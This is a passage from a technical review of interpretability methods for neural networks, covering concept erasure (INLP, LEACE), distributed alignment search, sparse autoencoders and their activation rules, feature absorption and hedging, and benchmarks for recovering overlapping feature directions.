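Both methods also assume that a concept has a single direction. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this in 46 image models. For the change from two to three, they paired similar images within one type, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, and compared the activation differences across pairs. Within a type, the differences always shared a direction to a statistically detectable degree. The two-to-three direction carried over to another type in only 47% of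 comparisons, and the dry-to-wet direction in 18%. A probe trained on a mixture of image types could therefore classify well without matching the direction for any one type.

### Removing a feature

Researchers delete features mainly to stop a model from using information such as a person's gender, or to test whether the model was using it. There are at least three ways to delete the first feature in the 60-degree example. With feature values of 2 and 1, the activation is (2.5, 0.866), and a perfect edit would leave w₂ = (0.5, 0.866).

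| Edit | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection along w₁ | (0, 0.866) | The second feature's vector, shortened and turned by 30 degrees |
| Orthogonal projection along v₁ | (1, 1.732), or 2w₂ | The second feature's vector, with half of the first feature's value added |
| Oblique projection, I − w₁v₁ᵀ | (0.5, 0.866) | The second feature's vector, unchanged |

An orthogonal projection uses the same vector both for reading the value and for subtracting. The oblique projection reads the value with v₁ and subtracts that multiple of w₁. This moves each activation parallel to w₁, at 60 degrees to the line through w₂, until it reaches that line.

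Projecting out the readout direction v₁ makes that probe useless but doesn't remove the first feature. The result is (f₂ + 0.5f₁)w₂. If f₁ and f₂ are independent with equal variance, the coefficient of w₂ still has a correlation of 0.45 with f₁, so a new probe can partly recover the first feature.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the projection step to remove information that a single projection leaves behind. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier, remove the data's component along the classifier's weight vector, and repeat with a new classifier until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They tested this on GloVe vectors for words with a strong male or female association. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

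The number of INLP rounds is weak evidence for Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. In the 60-degree example, INLP takes two rounds to remove a feature with a single direction, and the second round deletes everything else as well. The directions it finds are orthogonal because it removes all variation along each one before finding the next.

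*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) applied a single orthogonal projection to word vectors, along the difference of means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed other words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations, though most of its effects appeared after gender was already hidden from linear classifiers.

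Kumar and colleagues tested the damage INLP does by applying it to classifiers that didn't use the concept being removed. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. Successful removal should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. But whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data, enough rounds of INLP reduced its accuracy to chance.

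Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues stopped when accuracy first dropped, then changed the supposedly removed concept in the text. The classifier's predicted probabilities shifted by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before removal. A drop in performance after INLP is therefore not good evidence that a model was using the concept.

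### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It proves that, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Among all linear edits (with an added constant) that meet this condition, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

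LEACE whitens the activations, as ICA does, and uses orthogonal projection to find the part that correlates with the label. It then reverses the whitening on that part and subtracts it from the original activations. In the original coordinates, the projection is usually oblique. If the features in the 60-degree example are independent, LEACE gives exactly I − w₁v₁ᵀ. The mean squared change to the activations is 1, compared with 1.25 for orthogonal projection along w₁. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the simpler orthogonal edit along the difference of means is optimal when the data are centred and whitened.

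Earlier researchers preferred orthogonal projection because it finds the nearest point in a given subspace. But to make class averages equal, an edit only has to send certain directions to zero. LEACE chooses where to send the other directions so that it preserves more of the activation.

The difference was large when the researchers removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds. Even after INLP, classifiers could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. The largest effect on the model's predictions was in layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE, so conclusions about where the model relies on parts of speech would depend on the method.

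*LEACE* also tested removal from every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an orthogonal method called SAL raised it to 3.24. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. SAL also lacks LEACE's added constant, so the angle of projection may not explain the whole difference. In three of the four Pythia models, even LEACE raised the loss above that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

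Unlike orthogonal projection, oblique projection can make activations longer. In the 60-degree example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.577, 1). In some models, this made activations grow uncontrollably from layer to layer, and mixing in some of the orthogonal projection fixed the problem.

The guarantee also allows linear scores that contain information about the concept. Suppose a score is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both classes average 0, but the score ranks a member of the second class higher 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't make rankings uninformative. A nonlinear classifier may also find the concept.

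Correlation between features is a more basic difficulty. If the two features in the 60-degree example have a correlation of 0.5, LEACE subtracts f₁(w₁ + 0.5w₂) and leaves (f₂ − 0.5f₁)w₂. When f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, nothing remains. This subtraction is correct if the aim is to stop linear classifiers from predicting the label, because the second feature helps predict it, but it removes too much if the aim is to delete only the network's own representation of the first feature.

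Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give the example of a text that contains "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Grammatical number can then be inferred from the choice of verb even after an edit removes the number feature. To break such correlations, they split each activation into a concept part and an orthogonal remainder, then combine parts from different contexts.

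By this measure, the directions that LEACE found were only partly successful. Across several concepts in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, removing them eliminated 64% of the information about the concept on average, and the concept part alone retained 50%. The concept part also contained some unrelated information about the next word. Guerner and colleagues suggest that removal was incomplete because of correlations and nonlinear encoding. Overlapping features could also contribute, since the part of the activation along w₁ in the 60-degree example is f₁ + 0.5f₂, which includes some of the second feature.

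### Searching for subspaces that hold causal variables

Distributed alignment search starts with a hypothesis about how the network solves a task. For instance, a network that judges whether two pairs of objects match might first compute whether the objects within each pair are equal. The method looks for a subspace that holds each of these intermediate variables:

1. Multiply the activation by a learned orthogonal matrix, and assign a separate block of the rotated entries to each variable.
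2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and replace one variable's block in the base activation with the block from the source.
3. Rotate the activation back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts when that variable alone takes its source value, and adjust the rotation to improve the match.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the hypothesis. Researchers originally chose the size of each block, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it.

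The method's original paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found perfect alignments for variables that represented equality and entailment between words. But the entailment subspace could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the subspace holds only the hypothesized variable.

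*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the underlying assumption that one can transform the activation into orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable and one for irrelevant activity. If the transformation is a rotation, the variables must also be orthogonal in the original activation.

In the 60-degree example, suppose the two variables are 2 and 1 in the base input and 0 and 3 in the source input. A correct swap of the first variable would give 0 and 1. Swapping the part along w₁ gives 1 and 1, because it also brings in some of the source's second variable. Swapping the part along v₁ gives 0 and 2, which gets the first variable right but changes the second.

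Larger subspaces don't solve this. An exact swap has to transfer all of w₁ and none of w₂, so w₁ must lie inside the subspace and w₂ must be perpendicular to it, which is possible only if the two features are orthogonal. An oblique swap doesn't require orthogonal features. For example, replacing the rotation with the pseudoinverse W⁺ puts each feature on its own axis and gives 0 and 1.

Distributed alignment search can get a perfect score even when the variables' directions overlap, meaning they aren't orthogonal. Suppose two variables take only the values 1 and −1, their directions are 70 degrees apart, and the later layers use only their signs. A swap along the first variable's direction, w₁, leaves the second variable unchanged and sets the first to within 0.68 of its intended value, so its sign is always correct. A perfect score is therefore evidence that any overlap is harmless on the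 tested inputs, but not that the directions are orthogonal.

### Forcing probes to be orthogonal

Researchers can also require probes for different properties to have orthogonal weight vectors. In the 60-degree example the exact readouts are 120 degrees apart, so this constraint must reduce accuracy. If the first probe is v₁, the second must lie along w₂. The second probe then reads f₂ + 0.5f₁ and, assuming the feature values are independent with equal variance, explains 80% of the second feature's variance rather than all of it. If the two probes instead share the adjustment equally, each turns by 15 degrees and explains 93% of its feature's variance.

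Orthogonal probes can be accurate even when the features are far from orthogonal. Their accuracy is weak evidence about the network's geometry unless the researcher also trains probes without the orthogonality constraint and finds that they are no more accurate.

INLP requires successive probes for the same property to be orthogonal. Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten of its directions with ten that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen by hand, using word pairs such as "she" and "he". A linear classifier could identify a word's gender association with 54.4% accuracy after the INLP directions were removed, compared with 80.7% after the hand-chosen ones were removed. But the INLP directions were also learned from thousands of labelled words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of orthogonality.

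Even without an orthogonality constraint, some probing methods can find more orthogonal concept vectors than others. *SwordBench* (2026) compared several methods for finding concept vectors in image models. Two maximum-margin classifiers, logistic regression and linear support vector machines, detected concepts best. Such trained methods also separated the vectors best when concepts often occurred together. Vectors calculated from simple statistics could be less orthogonal, but were closer to the true directions in cleaner datasets.

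In the 60-degree example, if the two feature values have a correlation of 0.5, their difference-of-means vectors are only 22 degrees apart, because each vector includes some of the other feature's direction. Exact readouts are 120 degrees apart whatever the correlation. Neither angle matches the 60 degrees between the features, which suggests that greater orthogonality between probe vectors doesn't make them better estimates of the feature directions.

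## Sparse autoencoders and correlated features

Unlike linear probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, and they can learn many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, with any angles between them. However, most SAEs compute each feature's activation from a single dot product, which works well only if the directions overlap little. Training can also produce angles between the learned directions that don't exist between the network's own features, especially when features tend to occur together.

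### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

An SAE has an encoder, which estimates how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The vector eᵢ is the encoder direction of latent i, which serves as a readout direction, and dᵢ is its dictionary direction, usually scaled to length one. The vector b and the numbers cᵢ are learned biases. The function σ is an activation rule that sets most of the values to zero. Training minimises

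‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets its strength. Many researchers also add a small term that revives latents which never activate.

Three activation rules are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero. The penalty is usually the sum of the latent values, called an L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so k is only an average.
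- JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty usually counts the active latents.

An L1 penalty makes the values of an SAE's active latents too small. If a latent's correct value is f, the loss (f − z)² + λz is lowest at z = f − λ/2. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a toy network by keeping the same latents active and re-optimising only their values. The values rose by 22.5% in an SAE with an L1 penalty and changed by less than 0.1% in a TopK SAE.

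### Reading overlapping features in one pass

The loss has no explicit term for the angles between feature directions. The decoder can reconstruct an activation from directions at any angle if the encoder supplies the right values. But the encoder computes each latent's value from a separate dot product, without first determining which other features are present.

In the earlier 60-degree example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866). Suppose an SAE has learned both directions exactly and has a tied encoder, so each latent's encoder direction equals its dictionary direction. If only the first feature is present, with the value 2, the activation is (2, 0). The first latent correctly receives 2, but the second receives 2 × 0.5 = 1. Because this false value is positive, a ReLU doesn't remove it.

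A bias of −1 on each latent removes it, but also lowers the first latent's value to 1, half its correct value. If only the second feature is present, with value 1, the same bias lowers its reading to 0 and the SAE misses it. A JumpReLU threshold just above 1 avoids the shrinkage but still misses the second feature in this case.

TopK with k = 1 handles both of these inputs correctly, but when the features have the values 2 and 1 together, it returns 2.5 and 0. With k = 2, it returns 2.5 and 2 for the same input, and the false 1 reappears whenever the first feature is active alone.

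Separate encoder directions would solve the problem for these two features, since the SAE could learn the exact readouts (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155). But suppose the layer also stores a third feature along w₃ = (−0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees beyond w₂. Now w₂ = w₁ + w₃. Any encoder direction that gives a reading of 1 for w₂ must give readings for w₁ and w₃ that add up to 1, so at least one of those features causes a false reading of at least half its value. Every overcomplete dictionary contains directions that are weighted sums of others. If the overlaps are small, the false readings are spread over many features and each is small, so a low threshold can remove them.

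How small the cosines between directions need to be depends on how much the feature values vary. Suppose the encoder is tied, k features are active, and no two directions have an absolute cosine above μ. If every active feature has the value 1, each active reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and each inactive reading is at most kμ. A single threshold separates them if (2k − 1)μ is below 1, which is also the condition for a unique sparse explanation. If the values vary, (2k − 1)μ must be below the smallest value divided by the largest. For the 60-degree pair, whose cosine is 0.5, the largest value must be less than twice the smallest even when only one feature is ever active.

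Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) also say in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that theory guarantees recovery in one step only when coherence is low. The amortisation gap is the difference between the values an encoder computes in one pass and the best sparse solution. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes this gap as largest when features are correlated or hierarchical.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE that relies on near-orthogonality even more directly. When feature directions are nearly orthogonal, the squared length of an activation is close to the sum of the squared feature values. The SAE chooses the number of active latents for each input by matching these two quantities, and it reconstructs activations about as well as TopK without a preset k. In the 60-degree example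 with values 2 and 1, however, the squared length is 7 and the sum of squares is 5, so the two quantities would differ even if the SAE had found the correct values.

### What each activation rule assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) analyses encoders by the region of activation space in which each latent is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

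With TopK, a latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the inputs that activate it form wedges that spread out from a point. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle. Because k is fixed, it also assumes that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a summary by the same group, describes tests of these predictions on artificial clusters of points. On a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores, meaning they missed many of its points or were active on many points outside it. When clusters had different numbers of dimensions, TopK poorly reconstructed those with more than k dimensions. Similar problems appeared in a small language model trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

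Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which replaces the dot products with distances to learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It handled both kinds of cluster well. But these clusters are regions of activation space, and the additive model treats features as directions that combine with one another. The experiments are therefore good evidence that different activation rules find different concepts, but weaker evidence about how any of them handles overlapping feature directions.

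### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 1993, avoids false readings by accounting for one feature at a time. It starts with a residual equal to the whole activation and repeats three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every dictionary direction, and choose the direction with the largest one.
2. Add that dot product to the chosen latent's value.
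3. Subtract the same multiple of the direction from the residual.

If only the first feature of the 60-degree pair is present, with the value 2, the first round finds it exactly and leaves a residual of zero, so the second latent stays at 0 instead of taking the false value 1.

If the features have values 2 and 1, the activation is (2.5, 0.866), and its dot products with w₁ and w₂ are 2.5 and 2. The algorithm selects w₁ first, gives it the value 2.5, and leaves the residual (0, 0.866). The dot product of this residual with w₂ is 0.75, so the final values are 2.5 and 0.75, compared with 2.5 and 2 from the tied encoder. The first round assigns the activation's whole component along w₁ to the first feature, including the part that comes from the second feature.

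Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by re-solving for all the chosen values together after each choice. Here it looks for the x and y that make xw₁ + yw₂ closest to the activation, which gives the equations

x + 0.5y = 2.5 and 0.5x + y = 2.

The solution is x = 2 and y = 1, the true values.

Ordinary matching pursuit can also approach these values if it makes negative corrections. Two more rounds would give 2.125 and about 0.94. Costa and colleagues turned matching pursuit into an SAE encoder, MP-SAE, but their algorithm as written selects the largest signed dot product. After two rounds the dot products are −0.375 and 0, so it would select the 0 and the values would stay at 2.5 and 0.75. The papers on MP-SAE also restate a classical proof that the reconstruction eventually becomes as good as the dictionary allows, but in this example that guarantee depends on the negative corrections.

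### Tests of the matching-pursuit encoder

MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. Training runs several rounds of matching pursuit on each activation and adjusts the dictionary to reduce the final reconstruction error. This error never rises from one round to the next, so a researcher can use more or fewer rounds after training. By contrast, TopK SAEs often reconstruct worse when they use more latents than in training.

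Costa and colleagues first tested MP-SAE on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, against ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than the others at every sparsity level, with about half as many parameters. With 10 active latents per image, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Latents chosen in early rounds tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes.

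The longer paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), focuses on hierarchies and calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if directions at different levels are at right angles, while those at the same level need not be. This definition leaves open whether language models arrange their features this way.

To test recovery, the researchers built a tree of 20 concepts with known directions. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of these had three children each. A child could be active only when its parent was, and siblings were never active together. The directions started orthogonal, and the researchers then tilted siblings' directions towards each other to give cosines of 0 (no tilt), 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

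The MP-SAE paper compares MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents and requires each smaller group to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the first latents to represent general concepts.

| Cosine between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mixed parents into their children's directions | Sometimes kept them apart, but made siblings overlap negatively | Exact recovery |
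| 0.3 | Same mixing, with some of the sibling overlap recovered | Inconsistent | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | Partly recovered the sibling overlap | Missed the sibling overlap | Partly recovered the sibling overlap and kept the levels more distinct |
| 0.9 | Degraded | Degraded | Kept the levels apart but lost the sibling overlap |

The conditions suited MP-SAE. The 20 directions occupied 20 dimensions, so the features weren't in superposition, and parents were exactly orthogonal to their children. The other SAEs also had to match a target of 1.36 active latents per input, while MP-SAE could keep adding latents until the residual was small. Some of its advantage may therefore come from less pressure to be sparse.

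The researchers then trained SAEs on the final layers of four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. MP-SAE again explained more variance with the same number of active latents. In models that embed both images and captions, it also learned more latents that responded to both, whereas standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and text.

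The MP-SAE paper presents the method as a way to study one kind of structure and doesn't claim that it is a superior SAE. According to the paper, the method's assumption that features are conditionally orthogonal may fit poorly when concepts have no hierarchy, are entangled, or form categories. The paper also notes that the algorithm is greedy, so it may miss the best overall combination of features, and that it could be fragile when noise is high.

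### Measuring overlap with the Babel function

Coherence reports only the worst pair in a dictionary. To measure how much one direction overlaps with several others together, the researchers used the Babel function:

μ₁(r) = the largest possible value of Σᵢ |dᵢ·dⱼ|,

where dⱼ is any one direction and the sum covers r others. With r = 1, this is the coherence. For the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, μ₁(1) is 0.5 and μ₁(2) is 1, because the middle direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each of its neighbours.

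The Babel function also shows why matching pursuit tolerates features of very different sizes. Suppose k features are active and the largest has the value f. The reading along its direction is at least f(1 − μ₁(k − 1)), and the reading along any inactive direction is at most fμ₁(k). If μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) is below 1, the first choice is always an active feature, however small the others are. The same argument covers later rounds of the classical algorithm. This guarantee requires limited overlap, whereas a one-pass encoder with a fixed threshold also needs the values to be similar. Costa and colleagues note that matching pursuit can also work in highly coherent dictionaries if the large overlaps are confined to small groups.

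MP-SAE learned directions that overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, with higher Babel scores on MNIST, in the four image models and in a small language model trained on children's stories. But it rarely used overlapping directions together, as the latents active on the same input had lower Babel scores in MP-SAE than in standard SAEs.

The low overlap among active latents is partly a consequence of the algorithm. After each round the residual is orthogonal to the direction just chosen, so a nearly parallel direction is unlikely to come next. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the network represents co-occurring features in nearly orthogonal directions. The comparison across whole dictionaries is more informative because it shows that the angles between learned directions depended on the encoder, even though the SAEs were trained on the same activations.

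### Absorption and composition

Hierarchical features are a problem for standard SAEs because the sparsity penalty favors combining them. Suppose a parent feature has the direction (1, 0) and its child has the direction (0, 1). Each has the value 1 when present, and the child never occurs without the parent. An SAE with one latent per feature then needs two active latents whenever the child is present.

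If the second latent instead points along (0.707, 0.707), it can represent parent and child together. Every input then needs only one latent, and the reconstruction is still exact. On inputs with both features, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The two dictionary directions now have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the features themselves are orthogonal.

The parent's latent now has to stay off when the child is present. Its dictionary direction is still (1, 0), but its encoder direction becomes (1, −1), so it reads 1 for the parent alone and 0 for the parent with the child. Researchers call this feature absorption. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the example of a latent for "cities in USA" that is inactive on "New York" and "Detroit", which have latents of their own. They note that absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider. In the tree of 20 concepts,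 ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs consistently showed absorption even when all the true directions were orthogonal.

Composition is a similar effect that doesn't require a hierarchy or even correlated features. Suppose every input is either red or blue and either a circle or a square, with the four features along orthogonal directions and each having the value 1 when present. An SAE can use four latents for these features, with two active per input, or for their four combinations, such as "red circle", with one active per input. Both solutions reconstruct the data exactly, but the second has an L1 penalty of 1.41 per input instead of 2. In the second solution, the directions for "red circle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the red feature.

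The number of possible combinations limits how far a sparse autoencoder can combine features into single latents. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each latent represents a colour-shape pair. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but setting k below the number of active features creates the same incentive to combine them.

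Strong sparsity pressure can also merge siblings. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers children that share a parent direction of length one and each add a distinct part of length α. If the penalty is λ per active latent, representing k active children separately costs kλ. Using only the parent direction costs λ plus an error of kα². The shared direction is cheaper when λ exceeds

α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and two active children, the threshold is 0.5. If siblings are never active together, k is 1 and merging saves nothing. Zhang also calls this absorption, although merging hides the children, whereas in the "New York" example the parent's latent fails to activate.

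Newer designs try to represent hierarchies explicitly. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) requires that a child latent be active only when its parent is, and adds a condition that links their contributions to the reconstruction. It found parent–child pairs significantly better than existing SAEs did and was competitive on several standard benchmarks.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

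Making an SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. When an SAE has no latent for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of correlated features. It does this because representing two features imperfectly can give a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly.

Their simplest experiment used two orthogonal features and a single latent. The parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the child on 20% of those. The latent should have matched the parent alone, but it also contained the child's direction at about a quarter of the parent's strength, which put it about 14 degrees from the parent's direction. The first principal component of the same data also has a child-to-parent ratio of 0.25, so with only one latent, the SAE behaves much like principal component analysis.

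The result depended on how the features were related:

- When they were independent, the latent learned the first feature correctly, and the average contribution of the second went into the decoder bias.
- When they were positively correlated without a hierarchy, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented hedging. Mixing in the second feature would have made the latent active more often, and the penalty made this costly.
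- When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. A stronger penalty didn't help, because the negative part doesn't make the latent active more often.

With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. Correlation alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the problem in this toy setting.

Hedging can raise or lower the cosines between latents in a dictionary. If two latents for orthogonal features each include a quarter-strength copy of the same missing feature, their cosine becomes 0.06, almost three times the typical value for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. If one copy is positive and the other negative, the cosine is −0.06.

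Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, adding 64 latents, and continuing training with and without them. If an old latent had represented part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's dictionary direction should shift along the new latents' directions. They compared these shifts with the shifts along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it occurred in all of them, even at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than those with an L1 penalty.

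Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs. Changing each group's weight in the loss improved the balance between the two problems but didn't eliminate either.

Overlapping latents don't always indicate overlapping features. Even when features are orthogonal, absorption and composition can produce dictionary directions that are only 45 or 60 degrees apart. SAEs can also miss real overlap, as the Matryoshka SAEs did with siblings in the synthetic tree.

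### How well SAEs recover known features

Artificial data with known features can show when these errors matter, but the results depend on how researchers measure recovery. They usually take the cosine between each true direction and the most similar dictionary direction. When features overlap heavily, one latent can match several of them. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) creates overlap by mixing a shared direction into every feature with a weight of √0.7. A latent along the shared direction alone would have a cosine of about 0.84 with every feature but would not distinguish between them. The paper therefore compares methods only at the same level of overlap.

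A matching direction also doesn't guarantee that the latent is active at the right times. Bal compressed 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions and trained SAEs with 128 latents on the result. The network kept 22 of the features. In a well-trained SAE, each of these had a dictionary direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but for 2 of them the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, this happened for 17 features. One cause is that the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. Absolute cosine ignores sign, so a latent for one feature in a pair also counts as a match for the other.

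The same experiments show that an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately while recovering fewer features. On average, only about one of the 22 features was present at a time. A TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22, while one with k = 13 had a reconstruction error about 34 times lower but recovered only 11% of them. The larger k let the SAE build activations from combinations of directions that weren't features.

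*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The test is hard because k log(n/k), with k = 20 active features out of n = 3,200, is about 100, roughly the number of dimensions. Even a sparse solver that knew the true directions would probably struggle to find the active features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the directions in one version of the test, so the difficulty of the data doesn't fully explain the other failures.

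*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 0.15. About 34 features are active at a time, and some features are active much more often than others. Most belong to hierarchies, and many are also correlated in other ways. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than features.

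Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Linear probes trained on labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a one-pass linear readout could extract information that the SAEs failed to learn without labels.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed one property at a time. They varied the overlap by using 256 to 1,536 dimensions, which corresponds to typical nearest-neighbour cosines of roughly 0.25 to 0.10. More overlap lowered the variance explained by every design except MP-SAE. Strengthening the correlations between feature values had a smaller effect, generally raising the variance explained while slightly lowering F1, as expected from hedging.

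Making each feature's values more variable helped the SAEs find the right directions but lowered F1 for every SAE design. This fits the threshold condition for one-pass encoders, since a weak but real feature can give a smaller reading than interference from strong features.

MP-SAE had the best reconstruction on this benchmark but recovered the features poorly. As overlap increased, it explained more of the variance while its recovery got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAE fits the interference between features. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one will usually have a cosine of about 0.13 with the remaining activation by chance. Each extra round can therefore reduce the error without finding another feature.

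This doesn't contradict MP-SAE's exact recovery of the 20-concept tree, because that test had as many dimensions as features and few accidental overlaps to exploit. SynthSAEBench uses directions that are as close to orthogonal as its dimensions allow, so it doesn't include the strongly overlapping siblings that MP-SAE was designed to separate. Neither test combines the two conditions that Prieto and colleagues found in networks trained on word statistics, which had many more features than dimensions and overlapping directions for related words.

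## Dictionaries trained to have less overlap

Absorption and composition can make the directions in a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary overlap even when the network's own features are orthogonal. One remedy keeps the dictionary overcomplete but adds a training loss term that penalises cosine similarity between its directions. This can lower the cosines to about what random directions would have. Whether the new dictionary describes the network better depends on why the directions overlapped.

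### The 2024 proposal

In the LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) proposed adding the absolute cosines of all pairs of dictionary directions to the loss, partly out of concern that composition wastes latents. If an SAE has only three latents, using one for the combination of two common features can leave none for a rarer third feature. A wider SAE may have the same problem, because the extra latents can go to more combinations of the same two features at different relative strengths.

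Researchers at Anthropic found clusters of similar directions in their SAEs, such as directions for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. They thought these might summarise even more finely divided features in the network. Till suggested that the network might instead have three nearly orthogonal features, for the word "the", for mathematics and for physics, and that the SAE had learned the sum of "the" and each subject. These sums would overlap because both include "the", just as latents for "red circle" and "red square" overlap because both include "red".

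Till also suggested using the penalty to test whether the network's features are nearly orthogonal. If they are, an SAE with the penalty should find features that an ordinary one misses. If they aren't, its reconstruction should be substantially worse. A commenter on Till's post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. But Till warned that too strong a penalty could hide real features that are somewhat aligned.

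### OrtSAE

Comparing all pairs is expensive, since 65,536 latents form 2.1 billion of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise only each latent's nearest neighbour. At every training step they divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192 and find each latent's highest cosine with any other latent in its chunk. They then add

γ × the average over i of (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

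to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE, with γ set to 0.25. With 65,536 latents there are eight chunks, so each step needs about an eighth of the comparisons. Any two latents share a chunk in about one step out of eight, so the penalty reaches every close pair sooner or later. Because the maximum uses signed cosines, it doesn't discourage opposite directions, such as the antipodal pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

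Applying the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well and added 11% to the training time. Using 64 smaller chunks cut the added time to 4%, but the penalty then missed more close pairs. The average nearest-neighbour cosine was about 0.20 with 64 chunks and 0.10 with four.

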